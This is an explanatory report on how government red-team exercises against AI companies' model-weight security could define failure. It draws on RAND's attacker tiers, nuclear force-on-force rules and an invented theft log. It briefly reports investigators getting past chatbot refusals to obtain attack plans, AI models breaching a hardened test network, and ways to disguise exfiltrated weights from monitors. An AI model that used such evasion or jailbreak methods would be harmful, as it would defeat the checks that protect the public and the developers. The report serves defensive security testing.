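# Pass-fail criteria for government adversarial tests of model weight protection

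## What is being tested, and against whom

An adversarial test of model weight protection is a staged theft in which a team working for a government tries to break into an AI company and copy the file that holds its most capable model, while the company's defenders try to stop it. Nuclear regulators and financial supervisors already run such exercises against power plants and banks. Before an exercise starts, its organisers have to fix a failure criterion, the event that means the defence has failed. For a nuclear plant, they can start from target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment whose joint loss would cause the harm. Copying a model, unlike wrecking a pump or carrying off a canister, leaves the original in place and working, and nobody can retrieve the copy. Organisers could reasonably say the attacker has won on reaching the file, moving part of it, staying inside unnoticed,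 or altering it, and these events happen at different times.

### The file, and why a copy is enough

The target is the model weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. A company with a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights to itself and lets customers send in questions, so it can refuse requests, ban accounts and watch for misuse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". He was talking about models whose makers publish the weights, but a thief with a copy of a closed model's weights could also use them without those safeguards.

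A thief who has the weights needs very little else to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, lists computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. By comparison, the reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Refusals trained into the model offer no lasting protection either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on relatively few examples removed a model's safeguards and left its capabilities intact.

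*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares model weights with training methods. A stolen training method helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a weight file gives its holder a working model at once. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

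What the weights do have in the defender's favour is bulk. The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the precision at which the company stores each one:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, or 1 TB at 8 bits. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not terabytes of weights, and a transfer of that size takes time and is visible on a monitored network. RAND's working assumption is that the large size of frontier models makes copying them without permission easier to monitor or prevent.

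The weight file usually exists in several places. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a company must protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A company can encrypt stored weights, but ordinary hardware needs them in readable form, called plaintext, to compute with them, so plaintext weights exist wherever the model is running. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data inside a protected part of the processor during use. In mid-2024 RAND considered it promising but not yet ready for production. A government that tests only the public service leaves the other four environments untested, so its test plan should name the ones it covers.

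### Five attackers and five levels of protection

A claim that model weights are secure is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. Most discussion of weight theft uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to thwart the tier of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the tiers in full.

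| Attacker tier | Size of the operation | What it starts with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the company | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
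| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has sensitive access from the outset | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
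| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations |

The tiers classify operations, so one country can appear in two of them. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. A test plan that identifies the attacker only by country therefore leaves the level of effort unspecified.

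OC3 needs the most care because it covers both a ten-person criminal group and a disgruntled senior researcher. RAND puts them in the same tier because it judges that robust defence against either costs about the same, but the defences overlap only in part. A team that attacks from outside for three months simulates only the criminal group. Simulating the researcher requires a second exercise in which the team starts with an employee's access.

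The wording in the last column weakens as the levels rise. SL1 "can likely thwart" its attackers, SL4 can likely thwart most of them, and for SL5 RAND says only that a claim of protection could plausibly be made. These are statements about probability, but a single exercise shows only whether the defense held once. How much a good result shows about the odds is hard to judge, especially when the test team is weaker than the attacker it stands in for.

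For each level, RAND also describes a benchmark, a list of measures that experts consider the minimum. These minimums rise quickly, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, all weights except those in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

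### What a mock attack adds to a checklist

RAND warns against using those lists as an auditor's checklist, calling them neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its own analysis shows why. It identifies 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. Many of these work independently of one another. Protecting one copy of the weights makes no difference if the company has a second, poorly guarded copy somewhere else. An auditor who inspects only the official store will miss that second copy, while a mock attacker has every reason to look for it.

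The experts behind the lists also disagreed about what the lists achieve. RAND interviewed about thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and they largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed near the top of the scale. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others held that no system could be much of a hurdle to an OC5 operation. These positions cannot both be right, and an attempted theft would provide some evidence about which is wrong, while going through the checklist again would not.

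Gekker and colleagues also worry, as people do in other regulated industries, that once a company knows what the auditor measures, it may improve its score and leave its defences much as they were. They want assessments to examine how a company has implemented its controls as well as what its documents describe. They also ask for research into whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well later have fewer incidents. Such research is as relevant to mock attacks as to audits, since a skilled team and a mediocre one could report very different things about the same company.

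A mock attack leaves some defenses untested. A team that gets in with a stolen password does not test the locks on the machine room, and no government will let its testers extort an employee to see whether it works. Audits examine such weaknesses, though not in depth, and RAND's benchmarks include both audits and mock attacks. External reviews become mandatory at SL2. At SL3, the company brings in an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to designs and code, and has it test insider threats too. SL4 adds attempts to exfiltrate the weights (move them out of the company's systems without permission) and testers with experience dealing with intelligence agencies. At SL5, the company also looks for zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

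### Government testing in late 2026

Governments did a good deal of adversarial AI testing in 2026, most of it examining what a model can do or will say. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, evaluates model capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which the government scrutinises frontier models before public release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced US models can hack. A high score on those hacking tests gives a company a strong reason to guard the model's weights, but it is not evidence that the company can do so.

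On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each model started with network access but no login, and that its only goal was to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the network's research section. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

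The exercise tested the model against a fictional company, so it provides no direct evidence about OpenAI's own security. It has an unambiguous failure criterion, the recovery of one particular password hash. AISI could choose such a clear criterion because it had designed the whole network and needed only one goal to measure the models against. A real AI company has many servers, five kinds of environment and no single password whose recovery could serve as the criterion for all of them.

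The result also raises doubts about RAND's tiers. The median run cost less than a fifth of the budget RAND assigns to an amateur attacker. This does not show that amateurs can now match intelligence services, because the test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a misconfigured router gave them a better start than intended, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat a hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Still, RAND set its staffing and budget figures in 2024, when an attacker could not rent this kind of skill by the hour. A government that bases a test on those tiers today should also state which AI tools the mock attacker may use.

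The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a covert test of commercial AI products. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes the result, which GAO published on 18 November 2026. Investigators worked around the refusals of four popular chatbots, and each one produced a viable plan for a physical attack in under 12 hours. The exercise shows that a government office can play the adversary against live AI services without warning the companies. It tested what the chatbots would answer, and the investigators did not need to enter anyone's network.

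An external auditor might come closer to examining the developer's own defences. On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026.

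It is unclear whether those auditors will examine protection against weight theft. The accord sets no technical standards for what they must test and creates no government certification, so a company and its auditor could choose to include weight security. But the published aims concern models' capabilities and alignment, and controls to keep models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways, so a company could meet all of them even if its weights were stolen.

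### Proposals for tests of the developer itself

The plainest proposal comes from Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo asks the US government to run quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them. Their teams would use zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering (tricking staff into giving access), and would run some tests with an insider's credentials. Nevo argues that the agencies are needed because commercial testers cannot replicate the most advanced techniques of state-sponsored attackers. The wider programme aims to prevent malicious modification and sabotage of AI systems as well as theft.

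After each exercise, companies would have to quickly fix critical findings, which are serious weaknesses that the testers record. This duty is useful whether the company or the testers win. The essay does not specify what would lead the agencies to declare that a company had failed, so it leaves open whether an exercise would end in a verdict or in a list of repairs.

The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues also favours government-led tests, on the ground that teams with access to concrete intelligence can produce better assessments than commercial ones. It calls for protocols that settle the scope of each test, the handling of sensitive findings and the repairs afterwards, but does not list a rule for deciding who won. It suggests that continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional visits, and its model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which posts at least two full-time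 inspectors at every operating reactor site.

The agenda proposes specifications for top-tier red-teaming, meaning tests by the strongest available mock attackers, calibrated to a particular adversary. The paper reports that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to check compliance with existing AI security frameworks, and that the field has not agreed on what to test. Its experts ranked the specifications second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, though outside the top ten for importance. The cost-effectiveness score favours areas that matter relative to the effort required and that few people are already working on. The ranking therefore suggests that written specifications would be a useful improvement for fairly little effort.

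The ranking comes from a small group. Fourteen people scored the areas for importance at a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. Several authors also have a commercial interest. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments, and the paper acknowledges that new specifications could enlarge the company's market. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that this interest had influenced the paper. One of the three, Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, and Nevo is a senior author of the agenda. The attacker tiers, the call for government exercises and the call for specifications therefore come largely from the same circle of people. Their agreement counts for less than it would if separate groups had arrived at the same ideas, though that is no reason to reject any of the ideas.

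### An invented exercise

The following log is invented, including the company and the government exercise. It provides a fixed set of events so that readers can compare how the same attack would be judged under different failure criteria.

The company's best model has one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so its weights take up 2 TB. To avoid putting the real weights at risk, the test team steals a surrogate, which is a harmless, marked file of the same size. The terms "checkpoint" and "hash" also appear in the log. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes the file, a fresh hash will no longer match the recorded one.

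| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The organisers give the test team a foothold in the company's network. |
| Day 6 | The team has administrator credentials. |
| Day 8 | The team alters one stored checkpoint. |
| Day 9 | The team reads plaintext weights and starts sending the surrogate file out at 100 Mbit/s. |
| 10 hours into the transfer | An alarm sounds. By then 0.45 TB has left. |
| 16 hours into the transfer | The defenders cut the link. By then 0.72 TB has left. |
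| Day 11 | A hash comparison reveals the altered checkpoint, before the company releases the model. |

The volumes follow from the link's speed. At 100 Mbit/s, the link moves 12.5 megabytes a second, or 45 gigabytes an hour, so the whole 2 TB would have needed a little over 44 hours.

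## How nuclear attack exercises decide that a defence has failed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has run mock armed attacks on them, called force-on-force exercises, since the 1990s. Attackers and guards fight with laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and inspectors then judge whether the plant's defence worked. The NRC fixes a description of the attacker and a list of what the attacker has to destroy before the exercise begins.

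### The attacker a plant must defeat

The design basis threat is the NRC's general description of the people who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. A plant's security must be able to defend against them "with high assurance". The design basis threat has been part of federal regulations since 1979.

*§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), describes attackers who have military skills, are willing to die and know which equipment to target. They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances. They have silenced automatic weapons, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water. Someone inside the plant helps them, perhaps only by providing information, or perhaps by disabling alarms or joining the fight. The regulation also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water,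 and a cyber attack, but it doesn't specify the number of attackers.

RAND's tiers measure an attack on an AI company mainly by its staff, budget and duration, while the NRC concentrates on equipment, tactics and knowledge. The NRC also gives its armed group an insider's help from the start, whereas RAND's OC3 attacker is either a criminal group or an insider. The larger difference is legal. An AI company can decide which of the five tiers to prepare for, but a power plant has one required opponent, and a plant that would lose to a stronger force still meets the regulation. (The two fuel facilities that the NRC licenses to process weapons-usable uranium must also protect against a separate design basis threat of theft.)

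An exercise may use a milder attacker than the regulation describes. The law calls for exercises that simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), agency staff planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many of the threat's attributes any one scenario could include. They also planned to stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through unattended openings (narrow passages that cross a security boundary). The staff conceded that people might conclude the exercises no longer test the full threat, which would be true at least for those tactics.

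### What the attacker has to destroy

Most equipment at a reactor site could break without endangering the core, so the NRC identifies the combinations of losses that would endanger it. The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), a chapter of its inspection manual, defines a target set as the "minimum combination of equipment or operator actions" whose complete loss would probably cause significant core damage, or would drain the water from spent fuel and expose it. The definition assumes that operators take no extraordinary action to prevent either outcome.

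A small invented plant shows how this works. Its core needs a constant flow of water, and the plant has three ways to supply it:

- an electric pump, which can draw power from either the grid connection or a diesel generator;
- a steam-driven pump, which needs no electricity;
- a fire hose, which an operator can connect by hand.

The core overheats only if all three fail. The attackers can stop the electric pump by destroying it, or by cutting off both of its power supplies, so the plant has two target sets. One has four members: the grid connection, the generator, the steam pump and the operator's hose connection. The other has three: the electric pump, the steam pump and the hose connection. In symbols, with each letter true if the attackers have taken out that item,

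$$\text{core damage} = (G \land D \land S \land H) \lor (E \land S \land H)$$

where G is the grid connection, D the diesel generator, S the steam pump, H the hose connection and E the electric pump. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

| What the attackers take out | Four-member set | Three-member set | Core damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, generator, steam pump | 3 of 4 lost | 1 of 3 lost | No, the operator can still connect the hose |
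| Grid connection, generator, electric pump, steam pump | 3 of 4 lost | 2 of 3 lost | No, for the same reason |
| Electric pump, steam pump, hose connection | 2 of 4 lost | 3 of 3 lost | Yes |

The set is not lost if only three of its four members are lost. The number of items destroyed is therefore a poor guide to whether the core survives. In the second row the core survives even though the attackers destroy four items, while in the third, destroying three is enough to damage it.

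Guards can also use the overlap to decide where to stand. If they hold the steam pump, attackers cannot destroy all of either set, whatever happens elsewhere on the site. If they hold only the generator, attackers cannot destroy all of the four-member set but may still damage the core by destroying the other one.

The rule works only if the list is right. If the plant's engineers had mistakenly added the generator to the three-member set, attackers could disable both pumps and the hose connection, which is enough to melt the core, and the rule would record only three losses out of four. Omitting a set would be worse, because nobody would think to test it. The NRC therefore has inspectors review the sets separately. They completed 22 such reviews in 2025 and had no findings, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

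### From the mock attack to an outcome

In the 2025 exercises, inspectors first toured the site and used a mock-up of the plant to play through attacks. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they wrote scenarios aimed at suspected weaknesses. A mock adversary force then tried to reach the equipment and simulate its destruction. The plant used a second guard force for the exercise while its regular guards kept protecting the site.

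The company that runs the plant sees the scenario in advance. According to the NRC, the exercise takes place two weeks after the planning visit, and in that time the company can object that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat. The company also prepares the schedule of events for the controllers, who supervise the exercise. Advance notice reduces surprise, but it lets the two sides argue about at least some of the rules before they know the result.

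For 2025, the NRC sorted exercises into four outcomes. The right-hand column applies them to the invented plant, assuming the inspectors selected the four-member set.

| Outcome | Condition | Invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protect the selected target set | The guards stop the attackers before they reach any of the four items |
| Marginal | The guards prevent the loss of a complete set, but the attackers first simulate the loss of some of its members | The attackers take out the grid connection, the generator and the steam pump, and the guards save the hose connection |
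| Ineffective | The attackers simulate the destruction or compromise of every member of the selected set | The attackers take out all four |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly skews the exercise so badly that inspectors cannot determine the outcome | A controller makes a serious mistake, and nobody can tell whether the attackers would have reached the hose connection |

The "ineffective" row follows the manual, which is stricter than the report to Congress. The report calls an exercise ineffective if the plant did not demonstrate that it effectively implemented its protective strategy under its approved plans and the rules. That wording could arguably cover a badly executed defence that still saved part of the set. The manual's wording leaves much less room for dispute and is the better model for anyone writing their own criterion.

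The NRC may rate an exercise indeterminate rather than effective if the guards defeat the attackers with a procedure that neither the plant's strategy nor their training anticipated. The exercise is supposed to test the strategy, and a guard's improvisation is little evidence of whether the strategy works. Tests of computer networks need a similar category. The misconfigured router in the UK AI Security Institute's trial helped the attacker by accident, and a government testing a real company would want a way to set aside a result that depended on such an accident.

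The NRC added criteria for a "marginal" rating in 2012, but the manual chapter that took effect on 1 January 2026 drops the rating and has no explicit rule for partial losses. An exercise now counts as ineffective only if the whole selected set is lost. Inspectors can find an exercise effective while recording performance deficiencies, and the loss of three out of four elements in a set would most naturally be handled that way. If that reading is correct, a plant whose attackers had only one hose connection left to disable before the core would melt gets the same label as a plant whose attackers never got through the fence. The inspectors' notes would still show the difference.

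The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2022) explains that the old scheme gave the most points to an ineffective exercise, fewer to a marginal one, fewer still to an indeterminate one, and none to an effective one.

In April, the NRC's commissioners approved a different way of characterising outcomes, with an emphasis on learning (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). But the manual's contents list of 28 August (NRC, 2026) still includes the September 2025 chapter, so nothing had yet replaced its three categories.

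### The results for 2025

The NRC carried out 18 inspections in 2025, 17 of them at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Each should have included two exercises. Bad weather cancelled two and a lapse in government funding cancelled another, which left 33.

| Outcome in 2025 | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 0 |

About 91% of the exercises were therefore effective and 6% were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, the yearly number of ineffective exercises was 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2, for a total of eight. The NRC rated all eight as findings of very low security significance.

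Plants used to fail these exercises far more often. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that an earlier programme had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998. At 27 of those 57 (47%), the guards could not stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long criticised the NRC's security policy, but even he thinks that plants have improved significantly since then. He puts the current failure rate at about five to ten percent of plants a year.

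The two rates are not directly comparable because Lyman counts plants and the NRC counts exercises. If the two ineffective exercises of 2025 were at different sites, about 11% of the inspected sites had one. The public report does not identify the sites, and the details are in a non-public annex.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better guards and how much from the test. The nuclear industry manages both mock adversary forces that the NRC currently uses at power reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, administers one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra administer the other. NRC inspectors and Special Operations advisers supervise them to guard against conflicts of interest. A precise failure criterion does not make up for a weak attacker, because an exercise in which the attackers never get near the pumps counts as effective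 however good or bad the guards are. Still, the NRC reports that the exercises keep revealing weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in a plant's security plans, even at sites that have been through several earlier rounds.

### Why the rule works for a reactor

Failure is easier to judge partly because the harm is physical. Once attackers have disabled a complete target set, the core is likely to overheat even if they do nothing more. Engineers can work out the consequences from the plant's design, so inspectors do not have to guess what the attackers would have done next or whether they had the skill to do it.

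Even so, target sets can clearly show whether a defence has failed only after people have agreed how much physical harm counts. Lyman objects to a proposed NRC rule that, by his account, would define radiological sabotage by the radiation dose to the public. If he has read the proposal correctly, an attack that caused a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island would not count as sabotage, because the projected doses would stay within acceptable limits.

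The two sides also agree on the target set before the exercise, so neither can claim afterward that some other piece of equipment, such as a generator, was what mattered. In the 2022 technical basis, the NRC reported that inspectors who used qualitative criteria to grade mistakes in target sets had reached inconsistent and unrepeatable results. The agency replaced those criteria with a flowchart.

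Finally, destruction is visible. In an exercise, the attackers have to reach the pump and simulate blowing it up under controllers' supervision, and in a real attack the pump would stop. People may dispute whether a guard would have hit his target, but they don't have to search for evidence that the pump was destroyed.

### What changes when the target is data

Copying model weights does no damage in itself. The harm depends on what the thief does with the copy, which may happen months later in another country. Harm still follows with some of the certainty it has in the reactor case, because someone with a complete copy needs little else to run the model. But test organisers must choose when to count the harm as done, whereas at a reactor that point is determined by physics.

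The theft is also hard to observe, a problem reflected in the NRC's rules on safeguards information, its term for sensitive documents about a plant's security. Under the 2022 technical basis, when someone left such a document unattended, inspectors graded the lapse by the kind of information, how easily an outsider could have found it and how long it lay there. They treated the lapse as serious sooner if a page was on a desk in an unlocked building outside the protected area than if it was in a drawer in a controlled area, and they allowed more time for an encrypted drive than for paper.

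This grade did not depend on whether anyone had read the document. The NRC reasoned that disclosure is not necessarily within the plant's control, though inspectors who learned of a disclosure could pursue it through separate enforcement. In the same guidance, the NRC treated missing nuclear material differently and considered it lost if staff could not find it within seven days. A plant can detect missing fuel by counting it, but a company cannot detect stolen weights by counting files, because copying leaves the originals in place.

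A staged theft can avoid this difficulty. The test team knows what it took and can prove it by producing the marked surrogate file, so the organisers can reach a verdict even if the company noticed nothing. In a real theft, the company would have to find the evidence in its own logs.

Agreeing on the target beforehand is the part of the nuclear method that carries over best, but the sets look different. Suppose a company keeps readable weights on its public servers and on a research cluster, and also has an encrypted backup whose key it stores elsewhere. Then

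$$\text{theft} = P \lor R \lor (B \land K)$$

where P is a copy from the public servers, R a copy from the research cluster, B the backup and K its key. This gives three target sets, and two of them have a single member. The guards at the invented reactor could save the core by holding the steam pump, because it belonged to both sets. Here no item belongs to all three, so the company has to protect the public servers, the research cluster and at least one of the backup and its key. The formula is also only as good as the company's knowledge of where its copies are. A forgotten copy on an old server is another single-member set, and one that nobody has written down.

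Partial losses also have different consequences in nuclear sabotage and weight theft. If the guards save the hose connection, the plant can repair its pumps, and the next attackers have to start again. But a thief who steals a third of a weight file keeps it and needs only the rest on the next attempt.

In the invented AI exercise, the result under the nuclear rule depends on how the organisers apply it to weights. On day 9 the test team reads plaintext weights, and it has sent out 0.72 TB of the surrogate's 2 TB (36%) by the time the defenders cut the link. Under the NRC's manual, a member of a target set is lost if attackers have "destroyed or compromised" it. If reading the weights already compromises them, the team took a complete single-member set on day 9, and the exercise was ineffective before the transfer had properly begun. If the organisers treat the pieces of the file as the members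 of the set, the team got only some of them, and the exercise would be marginal under the 2025 categories and probably effective under the 2026 manual.

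## Failure when the attacker reaches the weights

Under an access criterion, the invented company failed on day 9, because the attackers win as soon as they can read plaintext weights, even if no data ever leaves the company. Nuclear security has a precedent for this criterion. Guards at some sites must keep thieves away from the material altogether, while guards at others only have to stop them from carrying it out.

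### How nuclear sites guard against theft

Guards at the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants must plan for theft as well as sabotage. Under a denial strategy, they must stop thieves before they reach the nuclear material. An exit-prevention strategy allows thieves to reach the material, but guards must stop them from leaving with it. The Department calls this "containment", a word with a different meaning in computer security. If both strategies fail, guards try to retake the material or chase the people who have it.

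The Department of Energy's draft *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997) gave the rule for choosing between these strategies. It reserved denial for Category I material, the most dangerous class of plutonium and enriched uranium, where an intruder who merely got in might set off a nuclear detonation, credibly threaten one, or assemble a crude device on the spot. Exit prevention applied to Category II or greater amounts that a thief could combine into a Category I quantity. Recapture, recovery and pursuit applied when the other strategies had failed.

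The draft is not binding, but the same strategies appear in the Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021). That order required sites with the most sensitive assets to plan for "denial or containment" and also for recapture, recovery or pursuit. The Department cancelled it on 5 August 2026. Under its replacement, the Department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), each site develops its own protection strategies in a security plan that a federal official must approve. Contractors whose contracts include the older requirements must still meet them until their contracts are changed. Whether a site must use denial today therefore depends on its plan and its contract.

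The new order still requires procedures for "fresh pursuit", in which guards follow suspects across jurisdictional lines. Recovering nuclear material is also an objective of the NRC's rule for spent fuel shipments, according to *10 CFR 73.37 vs. DOE CRDs* (2026), a comparison from PHMSA, the US agency for pipelines and hazardous materials.

Recovery makes sense for plutonium because it can't be copied, so guards who get a sealed canister back have undone the theft. Police who seize a laptop with stolen weights on it can't know whether the thief has already sent the file to someone else. The seizure may help convict the thief and deter others, but it doesn't undo the theft. The narrow exception is a thief who walks out with a physical drive, whom guards might catch in the car park before anyone plugs it in. Guards have no such chance when the theft happens over a network, because the data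 reaches the attacker's machine within moments of leaving the company's.

Stopping the weights from leaving works better, because defenders who cut the connection halfway through a transfer keep the attackers from getting the rest. They can't recover what the attackers have already taken.

### Classified documents as a closer comparison

The Department of Energy also guards secrets, which a thief can copy as easily as weights. For classified documents, its 1997 draft replaced the sequence of denial, containment and recapture with a requirement that contractors detect or deter unauthorised disclosure and removal from the site. Contractors also had to prevent people from seeing or overhearing classified information, so an outsider could defeat the protection without taking anything.

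Under the current order, suspicion of a loss is also enough for the more serious finding. The Department of Energy sorts security incidents into infractions, in which someone broke a procedure without causing a loss, and violations, in which a loss or compromise occurred "or is suspected". If an employee leaves a safe open overnight and investigators suspect that a visitor read the papers inside, they can classify the incident as a violation without proving that the visitor did. An access criterion treats weights in much the same way, because a company whose weights were reached fails the test even if nobody saw the file leave.

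The comparison is limited because the Department of Energy wrote this rule for reporting real incidents, not for scoring exercises. More importantly, reading a secret document compromises it because the reader can remember what it said, while a person who scrolled through model weights on a screen would learn almost nothing. Weights are easy to duplicate, like documents, but awkward to get out of the building, like nuclear material. Under the Department's 2021 order, guards at the exits of the most sensitive areas searched people, vehicles, briefcases and lunch containers for both nuclear material and classified documents.

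### The argument for treating access as failure

The case for the criterion depends on three premises:

1. A company cannot recall a copy.
2. Anyone who can read plaintext weights can usually copy them.
3. Defenders can rarely prove that nothing left.

If all three are true, organisers who wait for evidence of a completed transfer will declare failure too late or not at all. They would do better to count an earlier event as failure, one that the defenders still had a chance to prevent. The obvious candidate is the attacker reading the plaintext weights.

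Limits on outbound data, better hardware and stricter rules for staff can make weights harder to copy, but a company cannot recall a copy that somebody already has. The only partial exception is an encrypted file stolen without its key. The company can encrypt its own copy again under a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, which makes the stolen file useless for as long as the encryption holds.

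An attacker who can read the weights can also copy them, because a program that reads a file has the contents in memory and can write them somewhere else. Getting the copy out of the company is a separate problem, and the company can make it much harder. In 2024 RAND suggested physical limits on bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world, as one of several advanced measures that companies should start on early because they might take years. If every route out of the weight environment is slow enough, attackers who have read the whole file may still need months to send it. An access criterion would fail this company even though its defenders might have had ample time to stop the attack.

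Such a limit works only on the routes it covers, however. Attackers who can read the weights may copy them to an internal server with a faster connection, or to a drive that an accomplice carries out. They can also disguise the weights by encrypting them before sending them, so that software looking for weights finds only meaningless bytes. A cap on total volume still works against encryption. Nuclear sites have a similar problem, since metal shielding can hide plutonium from a radiation detector, so the Department of Energy had sites combine radiation detectors with metal detectors. Before organisers excuse a company from the access criterion because of its outbound limits, they should have the test team look for a way around those limits.

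Outbound limits also make it easier to show that a complete copy of the weights did not leave over the network. After an ordinary break-in, defenders can rarely prove that nothing left, because they depend on logs that an intruder with administrator rights may have altered. But if a meter outside the intruder's control shows that all the company's external links together carried 50 gigabytes during the intrusion, then at most 2.5% of a 2 TB file can have left that way. The company can rule out a complete theft over the network without knowing what the 50 gigabytes contained, though it can't rule out that someone carried the file out on a physical drive.

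The short duration of a test is a better justification for the access criterion than the defenders' ignorance, which is a problem in real attacks but not in a staged theft. A test team might have a few weeks, whereas RAND gives an OC4 operation a year and an OC5 operation several. If the testers could read the weights but ran out of time to move them, the result is weak evidence about attackers with more time.

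### Staff who may read the weights

Some researchers and engineers read weights as part of their jobs, so the criterion has to count reading as a failure only when someone does it without permission.

This wording works for a test of an outside attack, but not for one that simulates a disloyal employee. If the tester starts with an employee's permission to read the weights, none of that reading is unauthorised, so the company passes even if the tester steals all of them. Removing the word "unauthorised" doesn't fix this, because the company would then fail as soon as the tester used that permission.

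RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weight file, and recommended that companies reduce the number of people who have it. Other staff can use the model through a copy-resistant interface, which does not let them extract the weights. Once a company has done this, organisers can start an insider test from a typical employee's account and check whether the tester gets from using the model to reading its weights.

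A few people will still have permission to read the weights, and for them organisers need a criterion based on what leaves the company. Nuclear sites make a similar compromise. People who handle plutonium have to be near it, so guards check them on the way out. The Department of Energy also vets people in especially sensitive jobs through its Human Reliability Program, and its 2026 order tells contractors to enrol only as many people as effective operations require.

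### Reading the weights, running the model and holding a locked file

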